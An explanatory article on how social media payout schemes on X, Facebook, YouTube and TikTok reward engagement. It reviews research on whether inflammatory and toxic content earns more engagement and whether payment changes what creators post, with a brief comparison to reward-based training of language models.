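# Monetized engagement as a training signal for inflammatory content

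## How do platforms pay for engagement, and in what sense does the payment train anyone?

Most large social media platforms pay some of their users according to how many people watch, click on or reply to what they post. YouTube has done this for almost twenty years. TikTok began in 2020 and X (formerly Twitter) in 2023, and Facebook merged several older schemes into one in 2024. What To Fix's *From Content to Payment* (2024), a study of these schemes, estimated that platforms paid $20 billion to 5 million accounts in 2023, an average of $4,000 each. Critics have long worried that such schemes reward people for making others angry, since angry people also watch, click and reply.

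In June 2024 Robby Lefkowitz, bored at his job, opened an X account called Murray Hill Guy. By September 2026 X had paid him just under $80,000, Roytburg reported in the Fortune article *One of X's most notorious ragebaiters explains how the outrage business earned* (2026). His breakthrough came in the summer of 2025, when he posted a screenshot of a woman cancelling a date because the man would not tell her whether he had voted for the New York politician Zohran Mamdani. The post drew more than 50 million views, and his next fortnightly payment from X was "in the thousands". Since then he has posted mostly about dating. He comments on women's weight and sexual histories, and he posts recordings of women's dating profiles and asks his followers to judge their looks. He also earns money when other users pile on to mock him, and he told Roytburg that "any engagement is good".

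Engagement here means measurable reactions to content, such as views, clicks, likes, replies, shares and time spent. A payout is money a platform pays an account holder under a formula tied to engagement, and a creator is anyone who posts content and can earn payouts from it. Platforms count views and replies partly as proxies, or measurable stand-ins, for things they cannot directly observe, such as whether people found a post worth their time.

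Inflammatory content provokes anger or hostility, whether or not it is false or breaks a platform's rules. Toxic content is a narrower category, consisting of text that a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) scores as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable. Falsehood is separate from both, as Lefkowitz's posts show. A screenshot of a cancelled date can start an argument among thousands of people without containing any rude language. A post about "fat chicks" is rude whether or not its claims are accurate. In August 2026, he attached a stranger's photograph to a dating story that he later admitted he had made up, and the story was false regardless of its tone. Researchers measure anger, toxicity and falsehood with different instruments, so evidence that payouts increase one of them does not show whether they increase the others.

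"Rage bait", Oxford University Press's word of the year for 2025, is inflammatory content that someone posts deliberately to provoke a reaction. In Stanford's *Why we can't stop clicking on rage bait*, the communication scholar Angèle Christin says it usually shows a person confidently saying or doing something outrageous, with no nuance.

### What the platforms count

Twitter launched its scheme on July 13, 2023, days before it was renamed X. It paid creators from the advertisements shown among the replies to their posts. To qualify, afaqs reported, an account needed a paid subscription and at least 5 million impressions in each of the previous three months, an impression being one appearance of a post on someone's screen. Two weeks later, when X opened the scheme worldwide, Social Media Today gave the threshold as 15 million impressions in total over the three months. In August X cut that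 total to 5 million. Only views by verified users, meaning paying subscribers, counted towards a creator's payment. X's owner, Elon Musk, said scammers would otherwise use bots to "spam views to infinity" (Nairametrics, 2023).

That first rule tied payment to advertisements shown in the replies, which people didn't see if they read a post and scrolled on. When a post started a quarrel, people opened the replies, and some presumably came back to follow it.

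In October 2024 X dropped the link between creators' pay and advertising. According to MediaPost's *X Ends Ad-Revenue Share For Creators, Focuses On Premium User Payouts*, the new rule based pay on how much subscribers to X Premium, the paid tier, engaged with a creator's posts. Up to 25% of subscription payments would go to creators, and engagement from people on more expensive subscriptions counted for more. The change took effect on November 8, and The Washington Times (2024) noted that X had not made clear how it would calculate each creator's payment. Social Media Today estimated the new pool at about $4 million a month, compared with roughly $5 million under the old rule. It thought the incentives were much the same, because creators already had a strong incentive to prompt as many replies as possible.

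The last version of X's *Creator Revenue Sharing* rules lists impressions from verified users in the Home feed, the type of subscription those users hold, and the format of the post as influences on earnings, but gives no weights. X paid every two weeks, with a minimum of $30. Any subscriber with enough impressions and 500 verified followers could earn. Mercante (2026) pointed out in *X creates a new revenue model for creators* that this included people who copied others' posts or set out to enrage readers. X closed the programme in September 2026 and replaced it with one for original content.

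Meta, Facebook's parent company, introduced a similar scheme a little later. Meta's *Monetize More Content with Facebook’s New Streamlined Program* (2024) announced invitations to one million creators who were already earning through Facebook's older schemes. The new scheme covers photos and plain text as well as video, and Fortune (2025) reported that pay was based on engagement, total views and plays. According to Facebook (2026), the company pays for "qualified views", which exclude repeat views, views shorter than five seconds and views of posts that break its monetization policies. Longer watch time can raise the payout, and the rate varies with viewers' region. Reactions, comments and shares can raise pay indirectly by widening a post's distribution, which brings more views. Facebook paid creators nearly $3 billion under these arrangements in 2025, 60% of it for short videos.

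YouTube shares revenue with creators, so their pay depends on advertising prices as well as audience size. For ordinary videos, creators receive 55% of the net revenue from advertisements on the pages where people watch them. Short videos, called Shorts, play in a continuous feed where no advertisement belongs to any one video, so YouTube pools the revenue. *Turn views into income* explains the calculation. Each month, YouTube adds up the feed's advertising revenue and sets aside a share for creators after allowing for music licences. It divides that share among creators in each country according to their engaged views, and each creator keeps 45% of the allotted amount. For example, if a country's pool holds $1 million and a creator has 5% of the eligible views, YouTube allots that creator $50,000 and pays $22,500. YouTube also distributes money from YouTube Premium subscribers, who see no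 advertisements, according to how much they watch.

TikTok's formula has the most parts. *Introducing the New Creator Rewards Program* (2024) lists four measures: originality, play duration (watch time and the share of viewers who finish), search value (how well a video matches what people are searching for) and audience engagement (likes, comments and shares). An account's value to advertisers adds to the reward. Videos must run longer than a minute, and a creator needs 10,000 followers and 100,000 views in the past 30 days to enter. TikTok does not count fraudulent views, paid views or what it calls disliked views.

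That exclusion of disliked views is unusual. Otherwise, as far as the companies describe their formulas, a hostile comment counts the same as a friendly one, and a minute watched in dismay the same as a minute watched with delight. Christin says it hardly matters to creators who live mainly on platform payments whether the engagement is positive or negative, so long as people watch and interact.

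Most of the limits on provocation are outside the payment formula. Under its guidelines on what suits advertisers, YouTube can reduce or remove the advertisements on a video, and with them the income, while leaving the video online. Cinque (2026), in *Why Meta is paying for controversial content*, separates three decisions a platform makes about a post: whether it may stay up, how widely to distribute it, and whether to pay for it. Different systems make these decisions, and Cinque argues that at Meta's scale they may not act consistently, so inflammatory posts can earn money without anyone at the company intending to fund them. Adeyinka (2026), in *The Rage Bait Economy*, a commentary on Nigerian creators, points out that hostile reactions are not guaranteed to spread a post, and that people who feel provoked may mute or block the account.

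### One payout in numbers

Nigeria is a good place to see what the formula is worth to an ordinary account, because creators there have talked openly about their earnings. Techpoint Africa's *Nigerian creators are turning to rage-bait to cash in on X* (2026) reported a rate of roughly $8.50 per million verified impressions, before X made cuts in 2026. At that rate:

payout = $8.50 × (verified impressions ÷ 1,000,000)

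Only impressions from verified users earn money, so a creator whose posts collect 20 million impressions in a fortnight, half of them from verified users, earns $85. At that rate, reaching the $30 minimum takes about 3.5 million verified impressions. An argument that brings in another million adds $8.50, so creators earn more by getting many views and attracting verified users. Techpoint Africa describes creators who do this by posting deliberately contentious opinions on marriage, tribalism or current news and collecting the angry replies.

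Abazz, a creator paid in the scheme's first weeks, told Techpoint Africa that 58 million impressions in July 2023 had earned ₦220,345. That is about ₦3,800 per million impressions, verified or not, which was slightly more than the ₦3,560 that a month of the subscription required for payment cost in Nigeria at the time. Abazz advised building an audience by posting consistently and joining the discussion under other people's posts, and did not suggest provocation.

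The Nigerian rate does not match Lefkowitz's earnings. He has typically made between $3,000 and $10,000 a month, which would require about 350 million to 1.2 billion verified views at $8.50 per million. His most famous post drew a little over 50 million views, which would have earned about $425 even if every viewer had been a subscriber. The gap may partly reflect timing, since X changed its rules more than once and said in *Creator Updates + $1M Article Contest* (2026) that it had more than doubled the pool. It may also partly reflect the weighting by subscription, if more of his readers have the more expensive subscriptions. The reported rate could also be wrong. Nobody outside X can determine the cause, and most creators have the same problem when they try to work out what a post earned.

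### The learning loop

A training signal is feedback that makes a person, business or computer model more likely to repeat a behaviour. Payouts can act as a training signal through a four-step loop.

1. A creator posts, usually trying out more than one subject or tone.
2. The platform's ranking algorithm, the system that decides which posts a user sees and in what order, shows the post to some people, and the platform measures what they do.
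3. The payout formula turns part of that measurement into money.
4. The creator makes more of what paid and less of what did not.

Lefkowitz's history fits this account, since he concentrated on dating after one post about a date did far better than anything before it. Facebook more or less recommends this approach in its March 2026 tips, which tell creators to experiment with different kinds of content, watch what performs well and make more of it. The same tips warn against "engagement bait", such as telling people to watch to the end for no good reason. Cinque, who studies digital media, describes creators going over their dashboards to learn which subjects, formats and tones spread furthest.

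Small differences can add up in such a loop. In an invented example, a tenth of a creator's posts are provocative, provocative posts earn 10% more each than the rest, and every fortnight the creator adjusts the mix in proportion to what each type earned. If *p* is the provocative share now, the next share is 1.1*p* ÷ (1.1*p* + 1 − *p*). After twenty fortnights the share has risen from 10% to 43%, without the creator ever having to decide to become a provocateur.

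The loop can also work without any individual changing. People who earn money from their posts have a reason to keep posting, while those who earn nothing gradually leave, so the content changes as the mix of posters does. Christin describes a similar pattern, in which creators who went viral on outrage often tire of it and look for steadier income, but by then newcomers are posting material that is just as extreme.

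### How far the comparison with machine learning goes

A language model is a program that produces text, and its behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. In pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next word, or piece of a word, in a very large body of text, and a procedure adjusts the numbers to make the correct continuation more probable. In fine-tuning, which comes next, developers adjust the model further with a smaller, targeted set of examples or rewards. When they use rewards, the model writes answers, something scores them, and the procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Because people cannot score millions of answers by hand, developers often collect a sample of human judgments, typically which of two answers someone preferred, and train a second model, called a reward model, to predict them. Developers then use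 the reward model's scores in place of human ones.

Popularity can influence a model at several stages of training. The pretraining text may include widely shared posts, and developers may choose fine-tuning examples by how many likes they got or train a reward model on clicks or users' thumbs-up.

A paid creator most resembles a model in the part of training that uses rewards. Both try something, receive a number and shift towards whatever raised it. A creator can't tell from an $85 payment whether readers were charmed or furious, just as a model can't tell from a score of 0.9 why its answer did well. Both can also end up behaving in ways that nobody chose, because each step only favours whichever of the things already tried did better.

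Creators have motives and income besides the platform's payout, whereas a model in training changes in whatever direction the reward and the training procedure push it. Lefkowitz started posting out of boredom, and he says he stands by about 80% of what he posts; the rest is there to "get the people going". He and other creators told Roytburg that X's programme did not create the urge to post, though it helped change what appeared on the timeline. He also has income that does not depend on X's formula, including a coaching business and brand deals, one of which paid $1,500 for a single post. In Nigeria, a creator with 47,000 followers told Techsoma that nobody there was getting rich from X payouts, and that the verification badge was mainly useful for pitching to brands. Brand deals may not encourage the same posts as the payout. Controversy can build the audience that brands pay for, but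 Adeyinka argues that the backlash can drive away sponsors and damage a creator's reputation.

Payouts are also slow and hard to interpret. In reward-based fine-tuning, the score usually applies to a particular answer. X paid a single sum every two weeks for everything an account had posted, and YouTube pays for a June 1 view in the last third of July. Creators therefore face a severe form of what engineers call the credit assignment problem, the difficulty of working out which action earned a delayed reward. X's early payouts depended on advertisements shown to subscribers, so, as Social Media Today explained, a creator's total reach might have little to do with the payment. A TikTok creator told Fortune (2023) that rates there fluctuated for no apparent reason. Cinque notes that Meta shows creators an approximate rate per 1,000 qualified views but does not disclose how it weights the signals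 behind it. Many of the creators Christin interviewed were exhausted by unstable income and by trying to guess what "the algorithm" would reward.

The speed of views and replies probably matters, because a creator can see them within minutes and learn from them at once, needing only to believe that money will follow. This makes the effect of the payout hard to isolate. Lefkowitz's big post brought him about half his following as well as a good cheque, and he might have turned to dating as a topic for the followers alone.

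People can learn faster than the comparison suggests because they can copy each other. Techpoint Africa found users selling guides to earning on X for as little as ₦3,000, so someone who had never received a payout could start with the methods of those who had.

### Goodhart's law

Some of those guides taught creators to form groups and reply to one another's posts, which raised engagement counts without provoking anyone or increasing anyone's interest. The guides also recommended posting more than a hundred stolen videos or copied news items a day and marking every post as urgent.

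Goodhart's law applies to paying for impressions. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people try to use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the popular version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." X said it wanted to reward high-quality content that led to meaningful conversation. As long as nobody is paid for impressions, a post with many of them may well be one that people were glad to see. Once impressions bring money, creators look for the easiest way to raise them, which may have little to do with quality.

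Reply groups and rage bait both exploit the gap, but they call for different remedies. Reply groups produce fake interest, which a platform can try to detect and discount. Techpoint Africa reported that in February 2026 X's AI system, Grok, flagged nearly 80% of Nigerian creators for manipulating engagement, and X froze payouts. It is unclear how many of those flags were correct. Rage bait draws replies from real people who are actually annoyed, so a fraud filter would not catch it.

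Whether engagement is a good measure also depends on whose goal it is meant to serve. If a platform mainly wants people to stay and see advertisements, engagement still measures that when the viewers who stay are angry. It is a poor measure of what those viewers want, since they might say if asked that they would rather have seen something else. Companies that depend on advertisers and subscribers have some reason to care about this in the long run, though how much they care will vary.

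Goodhart's law does not predict which shortcut creators will take. The Nigerian guides sold several, and provocation was only one of the ways people there tried to raise their numbers. Payouts favour inflammatory content in particular only if anger brings in more engagement than the alternatives for the same effort, and that has to be measured.

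## Does provocative content earn more engagement than other content?

Twitter's ranking algorithm already favoured angry tweets in February 2023, five months before the company began paying creators. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues recorded the first ten tweets that the algorithm would have shown each of 806 American users. They compared these with the ten most recent tweets from accounts the same person followed. The algorithm ranked tweets by predicted engagement, meaning how likely the user was to react in any of ten ways, such as retweeting, replying or lingering on the tweet for at least two minutes. The chronological list used no such predictions, so a difference in tone between the two lists would probably come from the ranking.

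Participants installed a Chrome extension that collected the ranked feed while hiding it from view, and the researchers requested the chronological tweets from Twitter's data service at the same time. Participants then read the tweets from both lists, mixed together in random order. For each tweet, they rated how angry, sad, anxious or happy the author seemed and how the tweet made them feel. If the tweet was political, they also judged its leaning and whether the author showed hostility to political opponents, whom researchers call the out-group.

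Tweets in the engagement-ranked feed expressed more anger than those in the chronological list, by 0.47 standard deviations (SD). The SD measures how much the tweets in the chronological list varied. Social scientists conventionally call a difference of 0.2 SD small and 0.5 SD medium. The differences in sadness and anxiety were about half as large. The ranked feed's political tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the out-group, both by 0.24 SD, and left readers feeling worse about their opponents, by 0.17 SD.

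When Milli and colleagues compared only political tweets, the gap in anger grew to 0.75 SD, so the feed wasn't angrier simply because it contained more politics. The results were similar when GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, rated the tweets instead of the readers. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023) also found that Twitter amplified emotionally charged and toxic tweets.

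These audits examined what the algorithm selected, so unless it predicted engagement reasonably well, they don't show that anger attracts engagement. This hardly matters to someone hoping to be paid by X, because impressions in the Home feed counted towards earnings and a post that the algorithm favours gets more of them.

### What users said they wanted

Milli and colleagues also asked participants, for each tweet they had rated, whether they wanted to see tweets like it. Overall, people slightly preferred the engagement-ranked tweets to the chronological ones, by 0.06 SD, but for political tweets they preferred the chronological ones, by 0.18 SD. Twitter had found in internal tests that the ranked feed made people spend more time on the platform.

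The researchers then used the answers to build a third feed, ranked by stated preference (what people say they want when asked). They scored each of a participant's roughly twenty tweets 1 if the person wanted to see more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not want to, and kept the ten with the highest scores. This feed was happier than the engagement-ranked one, and less angry, partisan and hostile.

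Most of that improvement came from showing readers fewer tweets from their political opponents. Attacks on the reader's own party fell, but attacks on the opposing party were about as common as before. The new feed may also have left readers with a narrower range of views. However, the pool of tweets was very small, and the engagement algorithm had chosen about half of it, so there may have been few civil tweets from opponents to promote. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without out-group hostility, the feed became much less hostile without showing readers more tweets from their own side.

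The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users generally. The audit also covered only one point in time, and the algorithm influenced even the chronological baseline. Users often follow accounts that the algorithm has shown them, and the people running those accounts may already have learned to write what it promotes. If so, the comparison understates the long-run effect of engagement ranking.

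### Hiding toxic posts for six weeks

*Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025) tested how people behave when hostile posts are hidden, which an audit cannot show. The experiment began in the summer of 2022 with 742 people, most of them recruited through Twitter advertisements. Everyone installed a browser extension that recorded their activity on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. After two weeks, the extension began hiding toxic text from 391 randomly chosen participants and continued for six weeks.

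The extension used a classifier that predicts what fraction of people would call a text toxic, and it hid anything that scored above 0.3. Text could score above that without swearing. For example, "Women are not as smart as men" scored 0.63. The extension typically removed a post in under half a second and closed the gap it left. The recruitment material never mentioned toxicity. The extension hid about 7% of what the platforms tried to show these users, which cut the average toxicity of what they saw by 73%. The platforms did not appear to compensate, since the posts they offered to both groups were equally toxic throughout.

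The table gives the change in each measure relative to its average.

| | Facebook | Twitter | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active time | −9% | no clear change | −7% |
| Advertisements offered | −27% | −6% (weak evidence) | not measured |
| Comment sections opened | −24% | −13% | not measured |
| Toxicity of users' own posts | −30% | −25% | no clear change |

Participants saw fewer advertisements because they scrolled less. The researchers counted every advertisement the platform offered, including the few that the extension removed, so the hiding itself did not cause the fall. The 9% drop in time on Facebook came to 1.3 minutes a day, and the researchers estimated that Facebook and Twitter together lost about $440 in revenue across all the users in the study. Participants spent an extra 1.8 minutes a day on other sites, mostly social media such as Reddit. A platform that removed toxic posts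 on its own might therefore lose some of its users' time to competitors.

Likes, posts and retweets showed no clear change overall. The drop was mainly in activity that other users couldn't see, such as scrolling and opening comments. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues suggest that people may be willing to read toxic material but not to endorse it in public. Payouts based on views still reward toxic posts that people read but don't like or share.

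Participants' own posts and comments on Facebook and Twitter became less toxic once they saw less toxicity from others, which is evidence that toxicity is contagious. The extension never hid anything participants wrote themselves, and nobody had paid them to change, so some of the hostility on a platform is probably a response to hostility already there.

This evidence has three limitations. The extension worked only on desktop browsers, where participants said they spent 56% of their Facebook time and 61% of their Twitter time. A stricter method of calculating uncertainty weakened the evidence for a fall in overall engagement, though less so for Facebook. The study also had no comparison group for whom the extension hid posts at random, so some of the drop could come from disrupting a feed that the platform had tuned to hold attention. But the mix of topics barely changed, which makes it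 less likely that people lost interest because the political content was gone.

The experiment also measured the value of toxic posts to the platform, not to their creators. A nasty post might keep people on Facebook longer without earning its author any more than a pleasant one would. A second experiment by the same researchers is more relevant to creators. They showed posts to 4,120 people in an online survey and varied how toxic the posts were. People who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to click through to the comments, an increase of 18% relative to the average. Clicking took time and earned them nothing extra. The researchers attribute the clicks to curiosity.

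The researchers also asked people how much money they would want to read similar posts in a later task. People should ask for more if a post is unpleasant to read. There was some evidence that they did so for a hateful post, which they also found less entertaining than a similar neutral one. Swearing without hatred made no difference to the amount they asked for, and they found a post with it more entertaining than a cleaner version. Toxic posts attracted extra clicks, but people did not dislike all of them.

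### Likes, reposts and replies

People mostly like or repost something because they approve of it, but they may well reply to argue with it. *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) examined this difference among 715 American users of X in September and October 2024. Participants rated how important they found each of 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and security. The researchers then used a language model to label the values expressed in posts from the accounts participants followed, and worked out which values made a post more likely to appear in the algorithmic "For You" feed.

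For each person, the researchers calculated a correlation, from −1 to 1, between the person's values and the values in the posts. Posts from followed accounts matched people's values fairly well (an average of 0.30), but the algorithm's selection from those posts went slightly against their values (−0.15). The next table compares this selection with what people did themselves.

| Correlation with users' own values | Democrats | Republicans |
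|---|---|---|
| Posts the algorithm amplified | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

Replies made up only 6.8% of engagement, but code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues propose a feedback loop in which Democrats argue with posts they object to, and the algorithm counts those replies as interest and shows them more such posts. Democrats may also just see more posts they disagree with. Users in both parties liked and reposted content that fit their values, so *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), a summary from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, is too broad in reporting that people are more likely to engage with content they disagree with.

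The evidence on replies is thin. The researchers tracked engagement for 24 hours and obtained 961 usable events from 149 people. If 6.8% of those events were replies, the result depends on about 65 replies. A replication found largely the same pattern, except that the algorithm's selection aligned slightly with Republicans' values. Neither study tested the feedback loop experimentally. A post can also conflict with a reader's values without being provocative, as a calm post about tradition might.

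X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, nevertheless agreed with much of the diagnosis. In 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), Bier said that predicted replies had been the largest cause of people seeing rage bait, and that X knew angry replies were producing more of it. He said X had recently given predicted replies to friends' posts 15 times more weight, and that this cut rage bait roughly tenfold. If he is right, much of the reward for provocation on X came from one adjustable weight in its algorithm, and results from 2023 and 2024 may not describe the platform now.

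### Posts about the other side

The largest numbers in this literature come from studies that count shares directly. In *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021) analysed 2.7 million Facebook posts and tweets by American news organisations and members of Congress, most of them from 2016 to 2020. They counted the words in each post that referred to Democrats or Republicans, including politicians' names, and the words that expressed emotion. They then estimated how each kind of word was associated with shares and retweets, controlling for the account's follower count and whether the post had a link or a picture.

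Each word referring to the opposing party was associated with about 67% more shares overall, with increases of 41% for news organisations and 99% for members of Congress. Words about the author's own party had no clear effect on average. Negative emotional words were associated with 14% more shares, words that were both moral and emotional with 10% more, and positive words with 5% fewer. Posts that mentioned the opposing party also received many more "angry" reactions on Facebook, and more laughing ones.

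The paper's title refers to animosity, but its main measure is a count of names and labels. One of the most shared posts from liberal news pages on Facebook announced, in capitals, that President Trump had been impeached. It counted as an out-group post because it named Trump, and it got nearly 83,000 shares. Readers may well have been pleased or angry, but the wording was not hostile. A popular conservative tweet, by contrast, invited Americans to watch Joe Biden's "latest brain freeze". The 67% covers both kinds of post, so it partly reflects the news value of famous opponents. The much smaller 14% for negative words is closer to a measure of tone. *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media*, a later study, noted that researchers had still not formally tested how negativity and mentions of the out-group interact.

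Share counts also depend on how many people saw a post. Rathje and colleagues could not tell how far the platforms' algorithms had contributed, or who was doing the sharing. *Liberals and conservatives share information differently on social media* describes the same difficulty, which is that researchers without view counts cannot separate a post's appeal from its exposure. A post that gets twice the shares may only have reached twice as many people.

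The experiments are stronger on both points. In the toxicity survey, the researchers showed people posts, let them choose whether to open the comments, and compared posts on similar subjects. Clicks rose by 18%, which is probably a better guide to the effect of tone than the 67%, although it measures a different action on different posts.

### Where hostility has less of an advantage

On TikTok, videos attacking a political party seem to have spread further than videos supporting one, without provoking more reactions from each viewer. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reports 323 tests in which automated accounts watched partisan videos and then recorded what TikTok recommended. The attacking videos had more views and likes on average. Per view, however, the two kinds had largely similar engagement, and supportive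 videos drew more comments. The attacks' greater reach could come from TikTok's recommendations, the size of the channels posting them or something else. A creator paid by the view would earn more from that reach whatever its cause, but would not necessarily gain it by switching to attacks.

Results in the toxicity experiment also varied by platform, with the largest losses on Facebook and almost no change in active time on Twitter. In Rathje's data, negative words slightly reduced shares for conservative news pages on Facebook but increased them in every other set of posts. Milli and colleagues cite a separate Twitter experiment by Piccardi and co-authors, in which moving hostile political posts down the feed did not reduce how much people liked and shared.

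Much popular content is not hostile. Rathje and colleagues note that the New York Times articles readers emailed most tended to be positive, as did widely shared science articles. Even in politics, the advantage of hostility seems to depend on timing. *Ingroup solidarity drives social media engagement after political crises* examined 62,118 Facebook posts by American politicians, partisan commentators and media outlets over 25 days in July. After the crises, solidarity with one's own side drove engagement. About 8% of conservative posts and 7% of liberal ones expressed such solidarity, while 24% of conservative posts and 5% of liberal ones expressed hostility. If accounts posted whatever attracted the most engagement, they would presumably have moved towards solidarity at such times.

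The political focus of this research also limits how well it applies to paid creators, many of whom post about dating, sport or celebrities. Milli's finding on anger covered tweets of every kind, and the toxicity experiment did not select posts by subject, so the advantage of provocative posts probably extends beyond politics. But none of these studies compared what provocative and other posts by the same creator earn.

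### Why people engage with posts they do not want

Engaging with a post in a feed is often poor evidence that a person wants more like it. They may open the comments to find out what the fuss is about, or reply because a false or insulting claim seems to need an answer. Economists often treat behaviour as the best evidence of what people want, and call what it shows a revealed preference. On that view, someone who spends ten minutes reading a quarrel must have wanted to read it. Behaviour does have an advantage over surveys, since people may give answers that make them look good or that do not predict what they will do.

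Young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) distinguished the posts that draw engagement from those an ideal feed would put first. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), X users chose the values they wanted their feeds to reflect, and the resulting order of posts did not correlate with X's own.

Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and Stalinski (2024), in *A Model of Harmful Yet Engaging Content on Social Media*, show how a sensible person can spend longer on a feed that has got worse. The key condition is that the harmful content is complementary to time spent, meaning that it makes a further minute more tempting even though it makes the visit as a whole less pleasant. An invented example shows how this can work. Suppose a visit of *t* minutes is worth

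value = *b* × *t* − *t*² ÷ 20 − *c*

where *b* is the pull of each extra minute, the middle term stands for growing boredom, and *c* is the unpleasantness of having come across a quarrel at all. In a calm feed, *b* is 1 and *c* is 0. The best length for a visit is then 10 minutes, and the visit is worth 5. Now add a quarrel that raises *b* to 1.2 and *c* to 4. The best length becomes 12 minutes, but the visit is worth only 3.2. Time on the platform has risen by 20% and the user is worse off. Leaving at once would not help, because the user has already seen the quarrel.

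A company that sells advertising gains from the two extra minutes. In the model, users will pay less for a worse feed, so a company that relies on subscriptions has no such incentive, at least if people do not join mainly because others are there. X's later creator scheme did not fit neatly into either case because it distributed subscription revenue according to engagement. A creator could gain from a quarrel that made subscribers a little less likely to renew, because the creator was paid for the engagement while X bore most of the lost revenue.

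People sometimes say they want the hostile posts they engage with. In Milli's experiment, the feed built from users' stated preferences kept attacks on their opponents and dropped attacks on their own side. This may help explain why Rathje found that people shared posts about the other party so much, if those sharing them were mostly the poster's own supporters. Some inflammatory posts are popular because their audience wants them, and a platform that paid creators for user satisfaction would still pay for them.

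Removing hostile posts does not reliably make people feel better. *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that hid toxic posts from some of 664 users of Facebook, X and Reddit for six weeks. Among those users, symptoms of anxiety and depression rose by 0.15 SD, and the share with at least moderate symptoms rose by about 12 percentage points. Hiding the same proportion of posts at random had no such effect. The users who had toxic posts hidden also reported more loneliness, and the researchers suggest that filtering had cut them off from what those around them were saying and arguing about. The harm was greater for people who saw more posts from peers and fewer from big creators and organisations, so the finding may apply less to toxic posts by people who are paid for large audiences.

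## Does paying for engagement change what people post?

People learned what to post from other users' reactions long before platforms paid them. A creator who becomes more provocative after joining a payout scheme may be responding to the money, the attention or both, since the two usually come together. Research on unpaid users gives some idea of how attention alone changes what people post.

### Learning from likes

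*How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues, 2021) analysed 12.7 million tweets from 7,331 Twitter users, with a classifier trained to recognise moral outrage, meaning anger at a perceived wrong. People expressed slightly more outrage after their outraged tweets got more likes and shares than usual. Someone who averaged five likes and shares per tweet, and then got ten for an outraged one, would be expected to express 2 to 3% more outrage the next day.

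A scandal on Twitter could have increased both outrage and the likes it received, so the researchers ran two experiments with 240 people, who chose posts to share in a simulated feed. Participants learned to pick posts expressing outrage when those earned more likes. On Twitter, users also matched the tone of others in their networks. In ideologically extreme networks, where outrage was common, likes had less effect on how much outrage a person expressed.

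Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021) studied the timing of posts in *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*. They fitted a reward-learning model to more than a million posts by over 4,000 people. In the model, people keep a running estimate of how quickly likes come in and post sooner when the rate is high, because they would miss more likes by waiting. In an experiment with 176 people, changing the number of likes changed how soon participants posted again. This explains why popular users post more often, but not why they might become angrier.

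Likes can therefore push people towards outrage without any payout. To find out what money adds, researchers need a case where the payout changed but the attention each kind of post could get stayed the same.

### A blog portal that began to pay

The Chinese portal Sina.com had hosted blogs without advertisements for two years when it announced, on September 11, 2007, that bloggers could run ads and keep half the revenue. Sina had kept the plan secret, so bloggers could not prepare for it. In *Ad Revenue and Content Commercialization*, Sun and Zhu (2012) compared 4,200 bloggers who eventually joined the program with 26,974 who did not, using 4.4 million posts written between May 2007 and January 2009.

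Sina first tested the scheme on about 1,000 invited bloggers, whom the researchers excluded. In April 2008 it let everyone apply, but required at least 700 page views a week for four weeks. Early on, bloggers earned about $0.69 per 1,000 impressions, roughly 80 times the rate Techpoint Africa reported for verified impressions on X.

Sun and Zhu ranked the tags on posts by page views each month and called the top 150 popular. In August 2007 these included "stock market", "gossip" and "beauty". The 23% of posts with a popular tag drew 63% of page views. They also had two assistants pick out the popular tags that were salacious, such as "nude photo scandal". The table shows the average share of each blogger's posts in the two categories.

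| | Before the announcement | Trial period | Open to all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular topics: bloggers who joined | 27.9% | 33.1% | 41.2% |
| Popular topics: other bloggers | 12.1% | 12.4% | 12.5% |
| Salacious topics: bloggers who joined | 5.7% | 7.2% | 8.3% |
| Salacious topics: other bloggers | 2.3% | 2.2% | 1.9% |

The bloggers who joined had always written more about popular topics, so comparing the two groups only after the launch would exaggerate the effect of the money. Sun and Zhu therefore compared how much each group changed, a method called difference-in-differences. The share of posts on popular topics rose by 13.3 percentage points among those who joined and by 0.4 points among the others, which leaves 12.9 points that the general trend does not explain.

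Their statistical estimates range from 7 to 13 points. The lowest estimates count the effect only from the date each blogger enrolled, so they leave out earlier changes of subject that bloggers made to qualify. Counting from the announcement gives 9 to 10 points. The highest estimate, 13.0 points, also tries to correct for bloggers choosing whether to join. It predicts enrolment from how long and how often people had been blogging, since those with more practice were more likely to have the necessary audience. This correction works only if experience had no other effect on people's choice of topics after the launch, but experienced bloggers may also have been quicker to notice which topics were popular.

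Attention alone does not easily explain the change. Popular topics already drew most of the views before September 2007, and Sun and Zhu found little evidence that the two groups were diverging before then. Bloggers who had been below the page-view requirement, and so had the most to gain from a larger audience, also changed more than those already above it, by 14.8 points versus 7.3 in one of the simpler estimates.

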